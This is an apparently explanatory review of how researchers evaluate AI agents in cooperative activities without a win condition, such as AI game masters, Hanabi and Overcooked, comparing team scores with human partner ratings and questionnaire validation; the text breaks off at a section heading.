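# Evaluating AI agents on open-ended cooperative tasks with no win condition

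## Why shared activities without a goal are hard to score

AI agents now join people in writing stories, improvising scenes on stage and playing tabletop role-playing games. Evaluating these agents means measuring how well they take part. In most tasks that AI developers use as tests, an evaluator can check the result, such as whether an exam answer is right or a repaired program runs. Evaluators cannot check a story or an improvised scene this way, because no rule defines what counts as success.

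The same role-playing session can please some players and disappoint others, which makes it hard to score. Each player speaks for one character, while a game master (GM, or Dungeon Master in Dungeons and Dragons) describes the world, plays everyone else in it and rules on what the players attempt. Suppose four friends play with a language model as their GM. Their characters have cornered a bandit captain, and the adventure notes call for a fight. One player instead asks the captain about the brother he mentioned an hour ago. The GM drops the fight and gives the brother a name and a debt, and the group spends the rest of the evening looking for him. Three of the friends go home delighted, but the fourth, who built a swordsman and wanted the fight, goes home disappointed after an evening with little chance to roll dice.

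An evaluator could score this GM by checking its rulings against the rulebook, counting the planned encounters that the group finished, counting how often the GM took up a player's idea, giving the transcript to critics, or asking the four players. The dropped fight lowers the count of finished encounters but raises the count of player ideas taken up, and the players split three to one.

### What a score would need

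A win condition is a state that the rules of an activity define as success or failure, such as checkmate in chess. Dropping the ball is also a win condition in a table-tennis rally where both players only want to keep the ball going. Nobody can win such a rally, but the players can fail at it, so an observer can score it by its length. An open-ended cooperative activity is something that people or agents make or do together with no rule that defines success or failure for the whole activity. In a session of Dungeons and Dragons, for example, the rules settle many small contests, such as picking a lock or surviving a fight, but not whether the session went well.

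A participant's contribution is what that participant changes in the joint activity, compared with a stated alternative. Write V for the value of a session, and the GM's contribution is

V(the session with this GM) − V(the session with the alternative).

The subtraction is difficult because the evaluator has to choose the alternative, which greatly affects the answer, and because the rules of a role-playing game don't define V. Compared with having no GM, the GM contributed the entire evening, since the friends could not have played this game without one. If the alternative is a GM who runs the fight as written, it contributed the search for the brother and took away a fight the players would have had.

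Without a win condition, evaluators use a proxy, which is something they measure in place of the quality they care about. Product measures score what the participants made, such as a critic's grade for the transcript, while process measures score how they made it, such as whether each player had a chance to act. A good result on one kind of measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A game master who overrides the players can still produce a good transcript, and players can enjoy a session whose story no outsider would finish. A proxy can also stop tracking the quality once developers train an agent to score well on that proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

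### The aim of a game and the reason for playing it

Games with a winner may seem to avoid this difficulty. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (third edition, 2014), defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". *The Forms and Fluidity of Game Play*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, illustrates the parts of Suits's full definition with golf. The player wants the ball to be in the cup, a state of affairs that anyone could describe without knowing the rules. The rules forbid the efficient ways of getting it there, such as carrying it, and the player accepts them just because they make the activity possible. Winning means reaching that state of affairs while following the rules.

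On this account, people adopt a game's goal for the sake of the activity of pursuing it, so the goal can differ from their purpose in playing. Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, describes someone who starts a round of Charades for fun but plays so aggressively that everyone else is miserable. That player may reach the goal but fail in the purpose. Nguyen would turn down free racquetball lessons because pulling far ahead of his spouse would ruin their matches, though he tries as hard as he can to win during a match. He avoids the word "success" because of this difference between goal and purpose. His spouse, for example, calls a party game successful if everyone had fun, regardless of how well she did by the game's own standard. Even a clear score can therefore be a poor measure of whether an agent is good to play with.

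Some games have no such goal. Nguyen agrees with critics of Suits that Fiasco, a role-playing game about telling a story, does not seem to revolve around obstacles. He describes playing a con man who confesses his crimes to a stranger in a bar. The choice is idiotic for the character, but Nguyen makes it because it improves the story. An evaluator who scored players by their characters' success would mark him down for playing well.

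Suits held that a children's game such as Cops and Robbers is a rally in acting, in which the children try to keep the story going as long as they can. The activity can therefore fail even though nobody wins. If he were right, evaluators could use its length to score its quality. Nguyen replies that children do not play like this. A child who agrees to be shot, and dies noisily, ends the story on purpose because the ending is exciting. The philosopher Thomas Hurka pointed out that players who wanted only length could chase each other in a circle forever.

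A defender of Suits could replace length with drama and say that the children compete to make the most dramatic story. Nguyen grants that someone could play that way, but he thinks children mostly pretend for the sake of pretending. His test is whether players could cheat. Players who take on obstacles can secretly dodge them, but it is hard to imagine cheating at playing House. Children do protest when the baby starts giving orders, which complicates the test, though Nguyen could reply that this baby has spoiled the illusion rather than cheated. The argument about length does not depend on the test, and it matters for evaluation because anyone can find a number to score make-believe, but that number may reward running in circles.

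Dungeons and Dragons mixes both kinds of play, which Nguyen shows with two ways a player can spoil the game. A player who secretly adds gold to her character sheet cheats but leaves the imagined world intact, while one who keeps stopping the game to argue about rules ruins that world for everyone without breaking any rule. Nguyen concludes that the players choose the form of play, and the rulebook can only encourage a particular form. The swordsman's game went wrong because his player came for obstacles while his friends came for a story. To give the GM a single score, an evaluator has to weigh that player's experience against his friends', and the rules don't specify how.

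### How much of cooperation an observer can see

If an activity's aim gives evaluators no standard for scoring it, they might be able to score the quality of the cooperation instead. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, notes that two people can paint a house together without cooperating, for example if neither knows or cares that the other is working. For the activity to be cooperative, he also requires mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, applies these three conditions to AI agents and explains each with an example of two flatmates cleaning their living room.

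Responsiveness means that each participant adjusts to what the other intends and does, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Flatmates who agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening are responsive only at the planning stage. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and requires that participants also respond to each other's actions as the work goes on. An observer can see much of this, as when the GM took up the question about the brother. If the GM is software, the evaluator can also restart the session from the same moment, give the player a different line and see whether the GM's next move changes. A GM that steers toward the fight whatever the player says fails this test. A change is only weak evidence of joint action, though, because the adjustments must also serve what the participants are doing together. Strangers on a crowded pavement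 adjust to one another without walking together, an example of Margaret Gilbert's that Bratman (2022) uses in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* to separate mere coordination from joint action.

Commitment to a joint activity is hard to observe. Each participant intends to do the activity with the other, but their reasons may differ. In Cila's example, one flatmate wants a clean room and the other hopes to find a lost earphone. An observer sees only that both keep going, which people also do out of habit or politeness. Commitment is easier to see when a plan fails and someone has to make a new one, so an evaluator can learn more by making a plan fail than by waiting for that to happen.

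The same goes for mutual support, the readiness to help the other do their part. The roboticist Guy Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, notes that Bratman requires only a weak form of it, a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstance. That commitment can't be observed in a session where nobody needs help. In the bandit session, the swordsman's player needed an opening and the GM never gave him one. A count of accepted ideas would miss that failure.

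Conduct may never be enough to show whether the three conditions are met. In an example from John Searle, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers then make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend. Some philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe doubt that the difference must be an inner one. The problem arises in practice with AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses Bratman's conditions as a diagnostic and describes agents whose behaviour mimics responsiveness and persistence, which creates a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity.

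One way to score an activity without a goal is to ask the agent's partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops a questionnaire scale for "perceived cooperativity", meaning how able a partner seems to contribute to a joint activity and how cooperatively that partner seems to act. The scale measures perception, so an agent that mimics cooperation well would presumably score higher. That may do little harm when an evaluator is scoring a contribution. If an AI game master picks up a player's story thread about a brother, it changes the evening whether or not it intended to. Mimicry matters more when the evaluator wants to predict what the agent will do in a different situation, where the mimicry may fail.

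Bratman's account also has limits as a standard for scoring agents. He confines it to pairs without a structure of authority, whereas a GM has authority over a whole group of players. In the 2022 lecture he offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary, so an agent that fails one of them might still be cooperating in some other way. His "common standard of success" for joint action requires only that the participants do the thing together, and nearly every session that reaches its end meets it, including dull ones.

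### Three purposes for one simulation

Whether the GM was right to drop the fight also depends on the session's purpose. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three purposes in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*. They develop Concordia, a software library in which language-model characters act in a world that an artificial GM runs. They adapt a scheme by the game designer Ron Edwards, who sorted role-playing game systems by whether they offer a fair contest, a good story or a consistent "little pocket universe", and use it to classify what a user wants from a simulation.

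An Evaluationist wants to know which AI system performs better, and so needs standard scenarios, metrics that rank the systems clearly, new elements introduced in a controlled way, and tests with different sets of partners. A Dramatist wants a compelling story, and so needs rich characters and a game master free to resolve actions in whatever way suits the story. A Simulationist wants a model of real social or physical processes, and cares whether causes have their proper effects and whether predictions hold in the real world.

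A design that serves one of these users can fail another. If the GM lets a hero survive a fall because he is needed in the third act, it satisfies the Dramatist but breaks the consistent physics that the Simulationist wants. Vezhnevets and colleagues also describe a GM that tries to raise the tension by telling the villain about later events in the plot. That would make a contest unfair and a model of real people inaccurate, since real people do not know the future.

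For scoring, the worst conflict is between the Evaluationist, who wants a clear success metric, and the Dramatist, who wants a game master (GM) to leave the scenario when the players do. To compare two GMs fairly, an evaluator gives both the same scenario. Holding the GMs to that scenario removes the freedom the test should measure, but letting them leave it means they run different sessions. The evaluator can average over many sessions to even out the luck, but each session still needs a score. Using the Evaluationist's success metric to supply that score adds a win condition that the activity never had.

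Vezhnevets and colleagues argue from Edwards's principle and from examples that one library can serve all three purposes but no single scenario can serve them equally well. They report no experiment on how much a scenario built for one purpose loses when used for another, so the size of the trade-off remains a guess.

### From shared scores to no score

The activities in which researchers have tested cooperative agents differ in how much of a standard the rules provide.

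| Activity | What the rules define as success | What an evaluator can compare with a partner's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | A score that the whole team shares | The team's score |
| Overcooked, a video game about cooking together against the clock | A score that the whole team shares | The team's score, also with another cook in the agent's place |
| Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest | Victory for an individual player | The result, and each player's promises set beside later moves |
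| Game mastering | Outcomes of single fights and attempts, nothing for the whole | Rulings on the rules; otherwise other people's judgments |
| Role-play in conversation | Nothing | Other people's judgments |
| Co-authored fiction | Nothing | Other people's judgments |
| Improvised theatre | Nothing for the whole, though an exercise may impose constraints | Other people's judgments |

Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy have goals and scores, although Diplomacy is only partly cooperative because players need allies whom they may later have to beat. In Hanabi, an evaluator can compare people's ratings of an agent as a partner with the team's score. If the two disagree, either the raters noticed something the score leaves out or they misjudged how much the agent helped, and the record of play can help decide which. Co-authored fiction has no such score, so when two judges disagree, the evaluator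 has only their opinions. A rating method that agrees with the score in Hanabi can detect help toward a score, but it would need separate evidence before anyone trusted it to evaluate work on a story.

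## Team scores and partner ratings in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players earn a single team score, which researchers can compare with people's ratings of an AI partner.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, but each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's eight tokens and points out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Discarding a card restores one token. A played card goes on its stack if it fits. If it does not, the team loses one of its three lives.

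The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, so scores run from 0 to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0 however many cards it has played. Many researchers count the cards anyway, so evaluators have some say in what counts as success even in a game with an official score. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) found that the choice of scoring rule matters considerably when an agent plays with strangers, because misunderstandings make the team lose lives.

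The team doesn't have enough hints to identify every card, so good players also draw inferences from which hint a partner chooses. If a partner points out a player's only red card without giving its number, the player can infer that the card can probably be played, because a hint about a useless card would waste a token. Players call such shared habits conventions, and much of the skill in Hanabi lies in using them.

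### Playing with copies and playing with strangers

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI research and set two challenges: self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself, and play with unfamiliar partners. Researchers usually test the second by cross-play, pairing the agent with agents it was not trained with.

Bard and colleagues trained agents for the two-player game by the same method in 50 separate runs, about a third of which stayed below 15 points, and kept the ten best agents. Each of these averaged 20 points or more with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply when they played with one another, in some cases to almost zero. The agents had developed different conventions. One gave colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another gave them to show which card to play. Either convention works if both players follow it. Bard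 and colleagues scored lost games as 0, so even a pair that played a dozen cards before its third mistake received 0.

Language models don't seem to fail in this way. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. When different models played together, their score fell between the scores each model got with copies of itself. Perhaps the models share conventions because they learned from similar text. No people took part in these games, so the results don't show whether anyone would enjoy playing with such a model.

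### SmartBot against Other-Play

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) paired people with two agents. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, including common human conventions. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting its play over many games to raise its score. Its developers discouraged arbitrary conventions that only a copy of the agent would understand, aiming for zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training.

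Earlier tests suggested that Other-Play would be a good partner. It averaged 24.1 points with copies of itself, 22.5 with other AI agents and 15.8 with people. Another learned agent did nearly as well with copies of itself (24.0) and other AI agents (21.1), but averaged only 9.2 with people.

Each of the 29 participants played three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play. The experiment was single-blind, so the participants did not know which agent they were playing with. After every game they rated twelve statements (called Likert items), such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). At the end they compared the two agents directly on eight questions.

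The team scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They favoured it on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they trusted more and which was the better player. They were split on which agent caused more mental workload. Some comments suggest that working with Other-Play took little mental effort because people had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

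Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored far better with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play and had higher totals with it than with SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot when asked which agent they preferred.

Any difference in how well the two agents played was too small or too variable to detect with only 29 participants, so the experiment cannot show that they were equally good. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner.

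Participants noticed how well their team was doing, since their ratings of the team's play rose with the score. But their ratings of the agent's play and of their own did not correlate significantly with the score.

### How much of a rating the score explains

Two agents are too few to show which qualities people want in a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested eight agents with 241 participants. One agent made random legal moves, two followed written rules and five were trained with reinforcement learning. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The analysis excluded the first game with each agent.

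After each block, the participants rated eight Likert items. Siu and colleagues added up six of them to get a teamwork rating: good teamwork, understanding the bot's intentions, feeling understood by it, trusting it, finding it predictable and expecting the team to do well in future. The sum left out the two items on how well the participant and the bot were playing. Siu and colleagues give its range as 0 to 35, although six seven-point items would span 36 points.

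The teamwork rating correlated only weakly with the score that the person and the agent reached together (r = 0.350, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 or 1 means a perfect one). A linear relation with the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings, which is the square of r. Without the random bot, r fell to 0.203 and this share to about 4%. With that bot excluded, ten extra points in the game, a very large improvement, went with a teamwork rating only about two points higher.

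The random bot affects the correlation so much because its team scores and ratings were both terrible. A low score helps identify a hopeless partner, but scores are much less useful for predicting which of several competent partners people will like. Still, the 4% probably understates how much people care about the result. Each average covers three games and depends partly on the luck of the shuffle, which weakens any correlation. Leaving out the two items on how well each side played may weaken it further.

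Siu and colleagues also looked for properties that developers could measure without human players. They had the agents play with one another and correlated each agent's average behaviour with people's ratings.

| Property of the agent | r with the random bot | r without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same type | – | 0.234 |
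| Score with other types of agent | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Variety of action-and-response pairs | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Dependence between one player's move and the next player's | 0.517 (curve) | 0.332 (curve) |
| How far its actions keep one meaning across situations | −0.028 (not significant) | −0.218 |
| Discarding a card known to fit | −0.447 | −0.200 |
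| Playing a card known not to fit | 0.332 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to fit | 0.421 | 0.166 |

Variety here means Shannon entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is how often the agent takes action x. An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. For the dependence between moves, Siu and colleagues fitted a curve rather than a line, and the best-rated agents were in the middle of the range. They suggest that too little dependence means no coordination, while too much may limit longer plans.

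Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score with other AI agents predicts people's ratings better than its score with people does. The table gives only limited support for this. When the random bot is included, an agent's score with a copy of itself correlates more strongly with ratings than its score with people does (0.447 against 0.350), but when the bot is excluded, the score with people has the higher correlation (0.203 against 0.168). The figure of 0.234 covers a different set of partners because it excludes the rule-based agents, which have no separately trained versions.

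The other rows are also based on very few agents. Each property measured in AI-only games has one value per agent, so there are at most seven values once the random bot is excluded. Any property that happens to rank those agents roughly as people did will correlate with the ratings. Many of the properties also correlate with one another, and Siu and colleagues could not separate their effects. They doubt that the preference for varied actions would carry over to other tasks, since people might want a partner in manufacturing to be repetitive.

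### Learned agents that people liked

In the 2025 experiment, people gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that limits what an agent infers from its partner's moves. At the first level, the agent learns to treat past moves as if a random player had made them, so it relies almost entirely on their literal content. At each higher level, it interprets them as the moves of an agent one level below. People can evidently like learned partners, so their dislike of Other-Play in 2021 did not extend to learned agents in general.

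Other-Play and a related agent, Any-Play, scored highest when paired with other types of AI agent, but people rated both low, and both scored lower with people than the Off-Belief agents did. In this case, the ratings agreed with the human team scores, and cross-play among AI agents was misleading.

SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable teamwork ratings in 2025, even though people had clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021. The two groups' different levels of experience may explain this. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants were classed as experts based on their self-ratings, while the 2025 group included many complete beginners. Novices in the 2021 experiment also rated the two agents about the same. An average rating therefore depends on the partners as well as the agent.

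### Bad moves and pay

People reacted strongly to moves that were visibly bad. In the 2025 experiment, they could press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card would not fit. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, the agent had thrown away a card that it could have known would fit.

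Agents that made more of these discards also received lower ratings. Siu and colleagues fitted a line in which an increase of one percentage point in such discards goes with a nine-point drop in the teamwork rating, a quarter of the scale. But no agent except the random bot made the mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the nine-point figure extrapolates beyond the competent agents that people played with. The correlation also does not show that the discards caused the low ratings.

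A good move can also look bad. Siu and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later saw as decisive. A partner who judges such a move immediately will mark the agent down for it, so partner ratings partly measure whether people understand what the agent is doing. That understanding matters in its own right in Hanabi, because players who do not understand a partner cannot use its hints.

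Participants also had a financial reason to care about mistakes, since they received $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, up to $30 in total. This should have made them value partners who helped them score, and so strengthened the link between score and rating. The link was still weak, which suggests that other qualities matter a great deal to people. However, the incentive was small, because one extra point in every counted game with one of the two agents was worth only 50 cents.

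Because a wasted life could cost the participants money, they may have resented bad moves more than friends playing at home would. The 2021 experiment also rewarded points, with a $50 prize for the highest scorer. Neither experiment included people who earned nothing for points, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the pay. The ratings describe what people want in a partner when they have a reason to score, and they may want something else from a partner in a story. Paying people by the point would also introduce a success metric into an activity that has no score.

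### What the record of play adds

A Hanabi evaluator can also examine the moves themselves. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure whether a partner's hints convey more than they literally state. They first calculate how often each played card would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Suppose that this information leaves eight equally likely cards, three of which fit. The predicted chance of failure is then 5/8. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one:

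convention gap = mean predicted failure − observed failure rate.

A positive gap means players failed less often than expected from the literal information alone. Fukushima and colleagues prove that over many games the gap tends to zero if the shuffle is fair, the player has no outside information, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information.

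The gap was 26.2 percentage points in recorded games between people, 16.4 points in recorded games between people and AI partners, and −0.6 points in simulated games between rule-based agents. The games with AI partners came from an older experiment that randomly assigned one of three agents to each game. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a predicted failure rate of 38% to 41%. Their plays failed 34.4% of the time with the agent that ignored intent when choosing hints, but only 14.4% of the time with one of the two agents that reasoned about intent.

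This comparison comes close to measuring a partner's contribution because it shows what changes when one partner replaces another. Two participants made 53% of the human plays, which would seriously weaken the result if the difference came only from them. But Fukushima and colleagues also found the difference from the agent that ignored intent when they compared games by the same participant.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better cooperation, and an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero. The gap also doesn't measure whether people enjoyed the game. Off-Belief agents had a gap of only 1.6 points at the first level and 21.7 at the fifth, yet Siu and colleagues found high ratings for this family, including its first level. The main limitation is that calculating the gap requires an exact list of the cards a player might hold. Nobody can calculate the chance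 that a line in an improvised scene will fail, so evaluators of such activities have to rely more heavily on what people report.

### How to validate a questionnaire

Evaluators who rely on a questionnaire need evidence that it measures what they think it does. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* shows how researchers gather this evidence. Besides the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, it covers the Teaming Perception Scale, which measures whether the pair felt like a team. Both use Likert items rated from 1 to 6.

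Christiane Attig and the other developers began with a theory that lists eight characteristics of a good partner, such as being reliable, open to direction and clear about its intentions. They turned these into 15 statements in everyday language for the cooperativity scale. For example, the idea that a partner should make its intentions obvious became "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". They wrote another nine items for the teaming scale, three each about the team, the person's own part and the partner's part.

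The developers then checked how well each item correlated with the rest of its scale. An item with a high correlation helps to distinguish good partners from bad ones. The correlation was low for one cooperativity item, about whether the partner realised that the two had different approaches to the goal. Participants were also unsure how to answer this item, and the developers dropped it.

Reliability means that a measure gives consistent results. A common way to estimate it is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

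α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If people's answers to the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and α approaches 1. The cooperativity scale's α averaged 0.93. A value this high shows that the items are consistent, but not that they measure cooperativity, because α would also be high if people gave high marks to any partner they liked.

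The developers tested the scale's validity, or whether it measures the intended quality, partly by comparing it with other questionnaires. As they expected, cooperativity ratings correlated most strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74 on average). Correlations with warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53) were also strong, although the developers had expected them to be weaker. Participants filled in all the questionnaires in one session, which may have made their answers more alike. A general impression of the partner could also explain the strong correlations.

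Another test of a scale's validity is whether good partners score higher on it than bad ones. In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent modelled on human play, and a learned agent trained with that rule-based agent. The developers predicted that the students would rate the partners in that order.

| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
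|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's part | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: one's own part | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The cooperativity ratings matched the prediction. The learned agent was rated far below the other two partners, and the person only slightly above the rule-based agent. On the combined teaming scale, the person and the rule-based agent did not differ significantly. The small lead for human partners may come from the label, because participants learned whether each partner was a person or a machine after the games but before giving their ratings. The gap between the two agents is more convincing, since both were labeled as artificial.

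People rated their own contribution nearly the same with every partner. Alpha for these three items was also low, between 0.37 and 0.50 in the Hanabi games. Hanabi leaves players little choice about whether to cooperate, so they may really have contributed equally each time. They may also just have a good opinion of themselves. Either way, evaluators can't learn much about how a partner changes people's contributions by asking people to rate their own.

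The developers have not yet compared the ratings with objective results such as scores or error rates, but they recommend doing so next. The order in the table confirms a prediction from theory, so it cannot show whether people gave the highest ratings to the partner who helped them most.

### Questions that assume a goal

Five of the nine teaming items mention a goal, and three of those, such as "The agent contributed to achieving the common goal", assume that the partners share one. A Hanabi player knows what this goal is. In the role-playing session with the bandit captain, one player wanted a fight and the others wanted to find the captain's brother. If the players had rated the GM on this item, they could have had different goals in mind, and the average would have hidden their disagreement.

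On the other two items, players rate whether each partner put their own goals aside for the other. These items worked badly in Hanabi. The developers point out that both players want the same thing, so they have nothing to put aside. The items could make more sense in role-playing. The swordsman's player did put aside his wish for a fight, but a high rating from him would not show whether he did so gladly or because the GM gave him no choice.

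The remaining four teaming items cover whether the pair were a team and supported each other, and they would be easier to use for tasks with no win condition. Most of the cooperativity scale would be too, since only two of the 14 remaining items mention goals. Two items fit the bandit session especially well. One covers whether the agent took in information that the person shared, and the other covers whether the person could influence how the agent proceeded. The GM that picked up the question about the brother would probably do well on both.

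A rating item can still make sense in a new activity even when a high rating no longer means a better partner. Predictability helps in Hanabi because players need to know how a partner will read a hint. But a GM may bore players if they can predict every twist, and it spoils its own surprises if it always makes its plans clear. Adding such items to a total score would reward the GM for being dull. The teamwork rating used by Siu and colleagues has the same problem because it includes predictability. It also includes an item on whether the team "would perform well in a future game", which assumes that the players agree on what performing well means.

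The developers have so far tested their scales only on activities with a goal: playing Hanabi, checking facts with a chatbot and, for the cooperativity scale alone, planning charging stops for an electric car. For new settings, they recommend a pilot study in which people also rate how confident they are in each answer. In the Hanabi study, these ratings showed that people were unsure how to answer the item about the agent putting its goals aside. A pilot with improvisers or role-players could find other items with the same problem.

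## One player's contribution to a joint result in Overcooked

In the cooking game Overcooked, one cook can often do the whole job, so an evaluator can compare what a team achieves with what a person achieves alone or with a different partner. In Hanabi, nobody can play alone and the team shares one score, so the score doesn't show how much one player added.

Researchers use a simplified version of the game in which two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot (tomatoes in some versions), wait for it to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving area. Each cook can hold only one item, and so can each square of counter. The team usually earns 20 points per soup, regardless of who did the work, and tries to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*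 (2025) points out that the cooks have to coordinate on two levels, dividing the jobs so that they don't both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and moving without bumping into each other.

Most experiments use some or all of the same five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Can one cook make soup alone? | What the cooks need to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | Staying out of each other's way in a small space |
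| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes, each in a separate room | Who does which job, since each room is close to different things |
| Coordination Ring | Yes | Walking in the same direction around a ring |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | Passing onions across a long counter to save walking around it |
| Forced Coordination | No | Passing every onion and dish to the cook who can reach the pots |

These experiments usually test zero-shot coordination, since the agent has never played with its human partner before. A game often lasts a minute or less, so the agent has little time to adjust.

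### Where scores and preferences part

Agents that train only with copies of themselves often play badly with people in Overcooked, as they do in Hanabi. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to solve this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately and kept three copies of each, from the beginning, middle and end of its training. Then they trained a new agent to cooperate with all the copies. The separately trained agents had different habits, and the early copies stood in for unskilled partners.

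In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents and earned 10 cents for each soup. After every two games, they reported which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. People paired with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soups, and people preferred it to every other type of agent.

Strouse and colleagues also compared two of the other types of agent. One had trained in a group of 32 agents that all played with one another, and the other had trained with a model that imitated recorded human games. Their teams did not differ significantly in the number of soups, but people preferred the agent trained with the human imitator (p = 0.003). Perhaps it moved in ways that people expected, although the experiment didn't test this. As with SmartBot and Other-Play in Hanabi, the two agents may still have differed in skill.

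The participants' comments suggest that they also cared about how their partners moved and shared the work. One noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved. This fits the recordings, in which the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Another participant was slower than the agents and liked partners who accepted tomatoes and plates from them. An agent that did everything itself might have served just as many soups with this person, but would have left them little to do.

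In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested how much people value control over a partner. In their first experiment, 59 people compared an ordinary self-play agent with one that had learned a wider range of habits. The second agent was clearly better at the task in four of the five kitchens, where it served more soups and most people preferred it.

In McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same agent. With one version, people could encourage or discourage delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot before each round. Another version showed its settings but did not let people change them, and the third hid them. After each round, people used a 21-step sliding scale to rate how enjoyable, predictable and effective their partner was.

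They then estimated the effect of control, holding the score, the kitchen and the settings constant. People rated the controllable partner 1.39 steps more enjoyable and 1.55 steps more effective than the one with hidden settings, which is about as much as one extra soup raised these ratings (1.23 and 1.25 steps). They also rated the controllable partner higher on both measures than the partner whose settings were visible but fixed, even though they found those two equally predictable. Effectiveness ratings can therefore mislead evaluators, because people rated the controllable partner more effective even when it had not helped them serve more soups.

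People also chose settings for a final round. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people will give up points for a predictable partner, despite being paid for each soup. But people had tried the controls for only three rounds per kitchen, so they may not have known which settings scored best.

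More recently, researchers have asked players about a partner's conduct in more detail. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with copies of itself in a vast number of computer-generated kitchens. It outscored agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen, and people rated it above all the other agents in the comparison. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. In their study, 73 people played one short game with each of six agents and then rated seven items from 1 to 5: whether the agent adapted to them, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way, frustrated them, was enjoyable to play with and coordinated well.

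The agent trained with both kinds of variety earned the highest score when playing with people, who also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way than the other agents. None of the seven rating items refers to a goal, so evaluators could reuse most of them in activities without one. The item about getting in the way may not suit a role-playing game, where a player may want the villain to do that.

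### Asking people whether a partner contributed

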